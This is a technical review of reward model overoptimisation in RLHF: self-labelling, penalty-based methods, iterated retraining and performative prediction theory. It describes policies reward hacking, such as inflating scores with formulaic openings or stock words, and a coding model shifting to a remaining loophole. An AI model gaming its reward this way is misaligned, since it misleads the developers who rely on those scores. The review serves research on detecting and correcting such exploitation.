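Training a reward model on its own labels can still help if its errors are unrelated. Suppose the model correctly prefers the accurate answer in 90% of pairs, and its mistakes in the other 10% have no common cause. Training on all of these labels strengthens the preference for accuracy and may correct some of the mistakes. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a preference for longer answers, training strengthens that preference too.

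Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to a standard training algorithm raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 points on summaries. They also prove that the upper bound on error is lower for R2M than for an ordinary reward model if a quantity in the proof is positive. This doesn't show that R2M's actual error is lower.

### An anchor made from the same scores

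Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, identify a problem with pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In one of their examples, the two responses were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both correct. Treating one as better trains the reward model to give weight to wording.

The SAVE method gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score for a prompt. Responses scoring above this prediction, called the anchor, count as good and those below it as bad, and the update pushes both groups' scores further from the anchor. SAVE skips prompts whose responses all fall on the same side. It also filters out responses close to the anchor, but this filter relaxes over time. With the published settings, a response must at first score at least about 1.1 points above or below the anchor, and from halfway through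 training the filter removes none.

In the example, the two answers scored 7.469 and 7.719 and the anchor was 5.375, so SAVE counted both as good. But the anchor is supposed to predict the group's average, which must lie between the two scores. An accurate anchor would have counted one answer as good and the other as bad, so in this case the anchor helped by being about 2 points too low. When Wang and colleagues used the group's actual average as the anchor, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 76.0% to about 69%. The method therefore seems to depend on the anchor mispredicting the group's average, perhaps because the anchor carries over what it has learned from other prompts.

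With the learned anchor, average benchmark accuracy rose to 76.7% or 77.3%, depending on which policy generated the responses. Continuing to train on old preference data gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses gave 76.0% or 76.1%. The benchmarks are fixed collections of responses, so the gains don't show whether the reward model became more accurate on the responses the policy was generating.

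The policies improved less clearly. For the smaller policy, training with SAVE raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 16.3% to 17.9% but lowered the uncorrected rate from 24.4% to 21.6%. For the larger one, the corrected rate rose from 51.7% to 53.3% and the uncorrected rate from 59.8% to 62.7%. Wang and colleagues tested R2M in the same way and found corrected gains of only 1.1 and 0.3 points. A language model judged all of these comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

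The theory behind SAVE describes training as a contest in which the policy finds responses that expose the reward model's errors and the reward model then learns from them. The proof assumes that SAVE's loss increases when the reward model's true error increases. But the loss depends only on the scores and the anchor, so it would be the same for two groups of people with opposite preferences, even though the assumption may hold for only one of them.

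### What happens where the answers are known

Researchers can check whether an evaluator is confirming its own errors by using mathematics problems with known answers. A common way to reward answers without human labels is to sample many from the policy and reward those that match the most frequent one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on errors in such rewards, gives an example in which the most frequent answer was correct for only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the policy's wrong answers vary, few of them match the most frequent answer even if that answer is wrong, so most still correctly get no reward.

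This protection disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows that when the majority answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards equals the share of responses giving the majority answer plus the share giving the true one. If training changes those shares from 10% and 5% to 80% and 2%, the share of wrong rewards rises from 15% to 82%. In one run described in *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

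*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced such a collapse to wrong labels. The accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before performance dropped, and training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, which they could do only because they had an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that methods without an outside signal can delay a collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

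Self-labelling doesn't always end this way, but according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when label-free training works. The paper examines whether the errors in a batch share a component, since unrelated errors partly cancel when the algorithm averages them. Reward models that learn from their own labels face the same risk. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains such a model, describes the spread of errors from noisy labels as a main challenge.

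### Penalties written by another model

A separate language model may recognise flaws that the reward model doesn't. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use one to look for exploitation during training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model's parameters alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y).$$

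The set $\mathcal{B}_t$ contains the penalties in force at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5, so a response with three penalised behaviours lost 1.5 points.

In Dynalize, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps. It looks for flaws in responses that scored above average for their prompt, since training already discourages the others. It can then add a penalty for one flaw, if that flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model judges every new response against the full list of penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty when no response in a training step triggers it. The policy's training continues without interruption during these updates.

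Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations. The researchers tested the trained model on MindEval, in which language models play patients and rate conversations from 1 to 6. The writing reward model had learned from human preferences between stories, and a benchmark scored new stories from 0 to 100.

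| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Average reward model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Dynalize ended with a lower reward model score and a higher benchmark score. Stopping the ordinary counselling run at its best point would have gained 0.30 of the 0.45-point difference without any penalties, but a developer would need an outside measure of quality to find that point.

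The exploited patterns were often trivial. In the ordinary counselling run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered that opening. Almost every story from the ordinary writing run contained the word "galactic". Other penalties covered replies with several questions or long restatements of the client's words, and stories in which villains gave in after a short speech.

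The benchmark results somewhat overstate the improvement in counselling. The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on a criterion that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which the penalties also target. The average gain on the other four criteria was 0.29. The model that proposed the penalties also rated the conversations, but ratings from two other language models showed similar or larger differences. No people rated the results.

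The proposer can also be wrong about what counts as a flaw. One counselling penalty applies to phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark". Some psychologists may consider such phrases good practice, in which case the penalty would override a preference the reward model had learned correctly. Baldo and colleagues don't report having clinicians review the penalties, but they note that psychiatrists often disagree when rating model responses, even with shared criteria.

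Dynalize can only respond to behaviour that the policy already shows across several responses, so it may miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 responses has about a 60% chance of being absent from a batch of 512. Dropping unused penalties makes the problem worse. In the writing run, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45.

### Retraining on the discovered behaviours

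A developer might hope to use any errors Dynalize finds to fix the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, trained a new reward model, and started a new policy run.

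MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Accuracy on the reward model's test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so test accuracy did not reveal that the new model was still exploitable. Baldo and colleagues describe the patterns in the new run as mostly different, but multiple questions and long restatements appear in both lists. Retraining seems to have left some old errors in place while the policy also found new ones. Similarly, when Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, their coding model moved to the third.

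The new labels came from the old reward model and a language model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well retraining on fresh human labels would have worked. Applying Dynalize to the retrained reward model still gave better MindEval scores than using the retrained model alone.

### Which kinds of drift these updates can correct

When the policy's outputs shift, reweighting the old labels can correct the reward model's fit only if enough of them are for responses like the new ones. Self-labelling helps only if the reward model already ranks most of the new responses correctly and its errors are unrelated to each other. Added penalties can correct frequent patterns that another model identifies as flaws, even when no old label covers them.

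All these methods risk drift caused by changes to the evaluator. Reweighting carries the least risk because each refit uses the original human labels. With self-labelling, each version of the evaluator learns from the previous version's scores, so errors can build up across updates. Dynalize keeps the original reward model, and a developer can remove a bad penalty, but the same response's score can change by 0.5 points each time a penalty is added or removed.

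None of the methods can detect when people's standards change. The reweighting formula assumes that people would still make the same choices, and a reward model that labels its own data keeps applying the old standards. With Dynalize, a developer could write a new standard into the proposer's instructions, but would still have to ask people whether the resulting scores match their judgements.

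## Does labelling the current policy's outputs and retraining solve the problem?

Labelling the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them greatly reduces overoptimisation, but some remained in the most systematic experiments so far. Researchers call this process, when repeated, iterated or online RLHF. Unlike the updates in the previous section, it gives the reward model new judgements of the responses it now has to score. In most of the controlled experiments, however, a larger model replaced the human labellers.

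### Fresh labels from 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, requesting labels at a rate inversely proportional to training time. To test whether the timing mattered, they also trained agents with all the labels gathered at the beginning. In this test, the task's real score, rather than a person, determined each choice. These agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early labels captures only part of the true reward.

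Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the researchers updated the reward models and policies and gave the crowdworkers the new policies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, explains that this should help because the first reward model learns from the starting policy's mostly low-scoring responses, which makes its scores unreliable at the high end. According to Bai and colleagues, the weekly updates added high-quality responses to the data, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. A controlled comparison with the amount of data held fixed supported this.

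Bai and colleagues also measured exploitation in the version without updates. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This test can miss a lot of exploitation because both halves came from the same collection of responses. If both models had learned to overrate long answers, their scores would still have agreed.

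Meta also collected comparisons every week for its Llama 2 chat models. Its reward models were the most accurate on test sets built from those models' own responses, although the rival reward models had not trained on such data. *Llama 2* (2023) calls reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final policy, and says that improving it directly improves the policy, other things being equal. As the length example showed, it is only safe to infer a better policy from higher accuracy if the test responses resemble those the policy will write during training.

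None of these projects could compare a language model's score with its true reward throughout training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did so by using a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round.

### Three choices in every round

Wolf and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate example answers, which also served as the reference policy. Each round then had four steps:

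1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold reward model marks one response in each pair as preferred.
3. A new reward model, always built from the same base model, learns from the labels.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the new reward model.

For the third step, the developer has to choose whether to use the latest 1,000 labels, all the labels so far, or a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from each round.

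The next choice is which reward models to use for scoring. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the newest one, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model.

The last choice is where the policy should start. It can go back to the reference policy, continue from where it finished the previous round, or start in between. For the in-between option, the researchers took a weighted average of the policy's parameters from the start and end of the previous round.

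The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a collection made for simulating human feedback. Each configuration went through four rounds of 6,000 training steps. Most configurations had eight random seeds, but the one that restarted from the reference policy and used only the newest labels and newest reward model had four.

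The KL penalty coefficient β was only 0.0001, so one extra point of reward could offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 10,000. The penalty hardly restrained the policy, which made overoptimisation easy to produce.

### What four rounds achieved

After the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, every method that restarted from the reference policy kept the gold score positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed over the rounds. For most methods, gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth regardless of the design choices. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the process would settle.

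Pooling the labels from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had been trained on 4,000 labels, while the first round's reward model had been trained on only 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with so few labels, so the extra labels may explain much of the improvement. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the starting policy, so their results don't separate the effect of adding labels from the effect of labelling newer policies' outputs.

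Their other results show that the source of the labels matters too. A reward model fitted only to the latest 1,000 labels was much better in the fourth round than in the first. A reward model fitted to 1,000 labels sampled from all the rounds was also much better than the first-round model. Three quarters of those labels came from policies that had already trained against a reward model.

Pooling probably also helps because the policy restarts from the reference in every round. It again writes the kinds of responses it wrote in earlier rounds before it reaches better ones, so the reward model has to be accurate on both. In the length example, a reward model fitted only to the longest summaries would push a policy restarting at 100 words in the wrong direction.

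When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling when the models had 160 million parameters. Both methods require every reward model to score every response, so the computation grows with each round.

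### Why the policy should start again

The starting point made the largest difference to how badly a run could go. Restarting from the reference policy was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs from the intermediate starting point improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised most did not recover, and the average did not catch up with that of full restarts.

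A better reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become too uniform. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If the policy writes in one bad style 99.9% of the time, it rarely produces a better response for the improved reward model to reward.

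Uniform responses also make fresh labels less useful. With the same policy, only about 2 of 1,000 labelled pairs would compare a response in the bad style with one in another style. Most of the rest would compare two responses in the bad style, and the reward model can't learn from those that the style is the problem. A developer who has let a policy overoptimise may therefore need to label responses from earlier policies or other models as well as the current one's.

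Restarting discards the progress of earlier rounds, so each round's policy can only move as far from the reference as one round of training takes it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that intermediate starting points might match or overtake full restarts after more rounds or with larger reward models. Larger reward models did help intermediate starting points, but no run was long enough to test whether more rounds would let them catch up.

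### Why average scores miss the worst errors

Studies of overoptimisation usually compare the average proxy score with the average gold score. Averages can hide errors that affect only a few responses. Suppose 1% of responses are mediocre, but the reward model overrates them by 4 points and scores them above all the others. The averages differ by only 0.04. But if the developer draws 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response will be an overrated one 63% of the time. The difference in averages becomes large only once training has made such responses common.

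To detect such errors earlier, Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of scores. At intervals during training, they had both reward models score the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions. They rescaled each set of scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)].$$

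Here $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the proxy scores, and $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from the gold scores. The function $k$ is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive if one has a longer upper tail.

With pooled labels and full restarts, the MMD fell at first in every round, then rose as the policy moved further from the reference. It rose fastest in the first round. The reward models therefore still went wrong at high divergences in later rounds, even though the averages had moved closer together.

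A low MMD does not show that a reward model is accurate, because it does not depend on which response received which score. Suppose the gold scores follow a normal distribution and the reward model reverses the sign of each one. The model gets every preference wrong, but the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero. The rescaling also removes any error that raises all the scores equally. A high MMD is a useful warning, but a developer still has to compare the scores or preferences response by response.

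### Updating after every batch

Wolf's policies trained for thousands of steps before the reward model received new labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shortened that interval to a single batch of 64 labels. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices replaced the human labellers.

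For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the policy generates 16 responses and the simulated labeller chooses between two of them. The reward model takes one small step towards fitting these 64 choices. The policy then takes a small step based on the updated reward model, using those 64 prompts and 64 new ones. The cycle repeats without resetting either model.

Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but the resulting policies were worse. Asghari and colleagues instead changed the policy update by adding a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. For a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the update is

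$$\Big(p(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability and the gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable. A further term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but the formula suggests a cause. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning and ε is zero, the update raises $y$ with a weight of 0.2 and lowers $y'$ with the same weight. Lowering $y'$ shifts probability to other responses, including ones the labeller has never judged. Over many updates, the policy may start producing poor text that neither the labels nor the reward model covers. With ε at 0.05, the weights become +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy stays closer to responses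 it has already generated. For pairs drawn at random from the policy, ε cancels out on average, so the benefit probably comes from the noise in individual updates and from the pairs the algorithm selects for having the highest and lowest scores.

The most efficient version of the algorithm also chose which responses to label. It added 100 small networks to the reward model and sent the labeller the pair of responses on which their predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral." and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair for which the labeller's choice would reveal almost nothing.

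With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels from the starting policy. Training for too long didn't lower the score for ordinary training, because the researchers kept the saved policy that did best on a test set. They also tested a method that retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 labels, much like pooling with restarts in Wolf's experiments. It also did better than ordinary training, but the version that chose its own pairs improved the most.

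The paper's 1,000-fold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and projected that one method would achieve with a million labels what the other would achieve with a billion. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they used. The projection also depends on the assumption that both methods eventually approach a 100% win rate. The tenfold reduction was measured, but the paper omits many of the details needed to reproduce it.

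Asghari's policy improved without restarting, while Wolf's continuing policies failed. The results may differ because of how long each policy trained before the reward model changed. A policy that takes a few small steps has little time to exploit an error before new labels correct it. After 6,000 steps, its outputs may have lost most of their variety. The experiments also differed in model size, update rule and number of labels, so this explanation needs a direct test.

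### Written criticism instead of choices

A choice between two responses records which is better but not why. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written critiques could reduce the number of responses an expert has to judge. The expert was again a language model. Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued and scored short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In a second task, Claude Opus 4.5 did the same for Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments.

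In each task, the evaluator was built from the same model as the policy. Ye and Benton trained the policy against the evaluator, collected critiques of the policy's latest responses, used them to update the evaluator, and resumed training. They compared the results with training directly on the expert's scores. That direct training used on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert judgements it used.

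| Method of updating the evaluator | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring instructions based on the critiques | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the evaluator's instructions helped with stories, but on research plans it did no better than leaving the evaluator unchanged. Each set of instructions drew on only 10 critiques, but the researchers used 800 to 960 judgements to choose among candidates, and another 100 each time they checked for overoptimisation.

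Fine-tuning changed the evaluator's parameters and made it more robust. The critiques mattered more than the scores. When an evaluator learned only from the expert's scores for stories, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps after every update, even with as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. An evaluator trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both, given the same number of responses.

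The clearest evidence for fresh labels came when Ye and Benton restarted the story policy's training against evaluators saved after different updates. An evaluator trained only on the starting policy's stories did not recover the full gain, but those from the second and third rounds did. On stories close to the starting policy's, all the evaluators agreed about equally well with the expert. The later ones agreed better only after several hundred steps of training, so a test on the starting policy's responses would not have shown the improvement.

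As in Wolf's experiments, overoptimisation was hard to reverse, so the runs with rewritten instructions included regular checks to decide when to stop. Measuring agreement between evaluator and expert could not fully replace those checks, because the expert's scores sometimes fell while the evaluator's scores were still positively correlated with them. A prediction based on the current direction of training usually showed improvement even when the policy was getting worse, perhaps because problems such as rambling or incoherence appeared suddenly.

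Ye and Benton tried choosing which responses to send to the expert, either by how much the evaluator's scores varied or by how far they differed from the expert's, and found no benefit from either method. Asghari and colleagues attributed much of their saving to choosing pairs, while Christiano and colleagues found that a similar method made performance worse on some tasks. The number of labels may explain part of the conflict, since Ye and Benton picked a handful of examples to put in a prompt, while Asghari and colleagues selected thousands of pairs to train a network.

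These savings are in the number of judgements, and the savings in time may be different. Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. If a person needed 15 minutes to read and criticise a 1,000-word story, the 3,000 critiques used to start the smallest fine-tuning run would take 750 hours. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

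### What happens when people do the labelling

In the experiments of Wolf, Asghari and Ye, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the final policy. Retraining can bring a reward model closer to its labeller, but it can't correct the labeller's mistakes. If the policy learned to write answers that the gold model scored too highly, both the new labels and the final evaluation would contain that error. The experiments measure how well retraining keeps a reward model in agreement with a fixed judge. They don't test whether people would prefer the results, or what happens when labellers tire, disagree or change their standards.

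Many groups have only a model to label outputs. Open-source projects usually can't pay for continual human labelling, so *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed recipe for online RLHF in which a preference model trained on public datasets replaces people.

Christiano and colleagues compared real and simulated labels. In most of their Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They suggest that labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors may explain the difference. Timing may also have mattered. A simulated labeller answers immediately and on schedule, but contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels could cluster around whatever the agent was doing at the time.

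The best recent evidence involving people comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators ranked responses in recent conversations, and the developers used refreshed data to train reward models and a new policy. They removed pairs of responses with large differences in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models wouldn't learn to reward those features. After the public launch, they compared each new version with its predecessor by giving the two to randomly chosen users for a week.

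Before the launch, people preferred new versions to the previous ones 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the corresponding figure from the reward models was 53.6% to 57.6%. The human and reward model figures come from different conversations, but one would expect a gap in this direction if each policy was still exploiting its refreshed reward model to some extent.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them. The exception, version 12, had the best reward model result of any version on conversations from the public, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, but it won only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. After its release, the number of people using the characters rose by 0.05%, while how much they used them fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the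 reward model, even after more than ten rounds of new data.

They responded by limiting each new version's reward model win rate to 65%, with a target of about 60%. They also now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and usage rose again. The limit is based on one failure and a few successes. It guards against a fall in usage, but usage may not match what people would say about the quality of the conversations.

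## Does repeated retraining converge, and to what?

Repeated retraining converges if each change to the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. If the responses change more, the reward model can cycle or diverge. Even if it converges, it may keep underrating good responses that the policy never writes.

The relevant theory is performative prediction, which studies predictors that change the data they will next be fitted to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers who look risky, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank refits its model to the new defaults, its interest rates change, which changes the defaults again.

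### When each round brings the fit closer

Write θ for a predictor's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear while that predictor is in use. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A predictor is performatively stable if this step returns the parameters it started with. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem about reaching such a point uses three constants:

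- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, as a function of the parameters. A loss with a flat bottom has γ = 0.
- The smoothness $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point change.

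If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, there is exactly one stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. The proof compares two starting points a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients of their average losses differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the two new fits are at most $L\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart.

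A one-parameter example shows both outcomes. Suppose the outcome being predicted is always $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is the squared error, so $\gamma/L$ is 1 and the next fit is exactly $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. Starting from zero with ε = 0.5, the fits are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. With ε = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, growing without limit. A stable point still exists at −5, but each round moves the fit further from it.

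Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever and no stable point exists. Retraining may still converge when the conditions are broken, but, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

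### Reward models as performative predictors

Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this framework. The predictor is the reward model, and the data it induces are the responses of a policy trained against it. A reward model is stable if a round of policy training, labelling and refitting leaves it unchanged.

The interest rates set using the bank's model affect whether customers default, but a reward model's score doesn't change which of two given responses a person prefers, as long as the labeller can't see the score. The reward model only influences which responses people judge, so the feedback is a form of covariate shift. If the reward model is well specified and has unlimited labels on responses varied enough to determine all its parameters, retraining converges after one round. The feedback matters when the model is misspecified or the labels are scarce.

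The theorem still doesn't cover ordinary practice. According to Wolf and colleagues, reinforcement learning generally breaks the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. A policy trained without a penalty always gives the response with the highest score. If A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.59, raising B's score by 0.02 switches the policy from always giving A to always giving B.

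### What the KL penalty buys

A KL penalty makes the policy react more gradually. The following bound is an original derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose an update changes every score by at most Δ. The exactly optimal penalised policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so each weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The total by which the weights are divided changes by at most the same factor, so no response's probability changes by a factor of more than $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. The total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses, is therefore at most

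$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{2\Delta/\beta} - 1\big).$$

For Δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.11 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

A slightly longer argument gives a tighter bound. The odds of any set of responses also change by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$, so the set's probability changes by at most $\tanh(\Delta/2\beta)$. For Δ = 0.1, that is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 0.1. In Wolf's experiments β was only 0.0001, so a change of 0.0001 in the scores could have moved up to 46% of the probability.

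Turning this into a proof that retraining converges would take several more steps:

- The scores of all possible responses must change by at most some constant $K$ times the distance between the old and new parameters.
- The theorem measures changes in the data by how far the distribution moves, not by total variation. To convert one into the other, any two labelled pairs must lie within some fixed distance $R$ of each other, as the reward model represents them.
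- The loss must be smooth and strongly convex. This holds for a reward model that is linear in fixed, bounded features and has a quadratic penalty on its weights, but not for a neural network trained in full.
- Reinforcement learning must find the exact optimum each time, whereas real training stops somewhere short of it.
- The developer must have unlimited labels in each round, or the proof must allow for sampling error.

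If all of these held, the sensitivity would be at most $RK/\beta$, and retraining would converge whenever β was greater than $RKL/\gamma$. Nobody has measured these constants for a language model, so developers can't yet use the formula to choose β.

In the length example, the whole loop is simple enough to calculate. Let the reference policy's summaries have normally distributed lengths, with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30. Each round, the policy restarts from the reference and trains against a reward model fitted only to the newest labels. In hundreds of words, a reward model with slope $a$ moves the average length to $1 + 0.09a/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The best slope for the new summaries is about 4 minus twice their average length, so

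$$a_{t+1} = 2 - \frac{0.18}{\beta}\,a_t.$$

This is the one-parameter case with negative feedback. A slope that is too high produces long summaries, whose labels then push the slope down. With β = 0.36, the average lengths in successive rounds are 150, 125, 138 and 131 words, and they settle at 133. With β = 0.15, they are 220, 76, 249 and 41, and the swings widen until the lengths reach some limit. The lengths converge only when β is above 0.18.

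The stable point is a good one here because, at any β, the stable reward model gives the same average length as training on the true reward with the same penalty. A weaker penalty brings that length closer to the ideal 200 words. At β = 0.15 it is 155 words instead of 133, but plain retraining never reaches that length.

### Reusing earlier labels

Keeping earlier labels can stop the swings. If the developer fits the reward model to equal numbers of labels from the last two rounds, the average lengths at β = 0.15 are 220, 148, 119, 180 and 161 words, and they converge to 155. When consecutive rounds overshoot in opposite directions, the errors in their labels partly cancel. This may be another reason pooling labels worked well for Wolf and colleagues, although their experiments didn't test it.

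Averaging helps much less when the feedback is positive. If the next fit is $1 + 1.2\theta$, consecutive errors have the same sign, so averaging doesn't cancel them. Averaging two rounds of data slows the error's growth from 20% to about 13% per round, but the fits still diverge.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that mixing in earlier data doesn't change which points are stable, only whether and how fast retraining reaches them. They also prove that, in the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, whatever mixture of past data is used, there are problems where the error shrinks no faster than by a factor of $\varepsilon L/2\gamma$ per round. Reusing data can therefore at most double the sensitivity for which convergence is guaranteed.

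Their main positive theorem uses different assumptions, measuring changes in the data by χ² divergence and combining the constants into a single number. Plain retraining converges if that number is below 1. According to the theorem, averaging the last two datasets raises the threshold to $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.155.

That threshold doesn't hold in general. Suppose a model predicts the average label for each of two equally common prompts, where every label is either +1 or −1. Its two predictions form a point in a plane, confined to a small disc around zero. The next labels average 1.1 times that point, rotated by 6 degrees. This case meets the stated assumptions with a constant of about 1.11, and its only stable point is zero. But even with averaging, the point's distance from zero grows by about 7% per round until it reaches the edge of the disc, where it circles forever.

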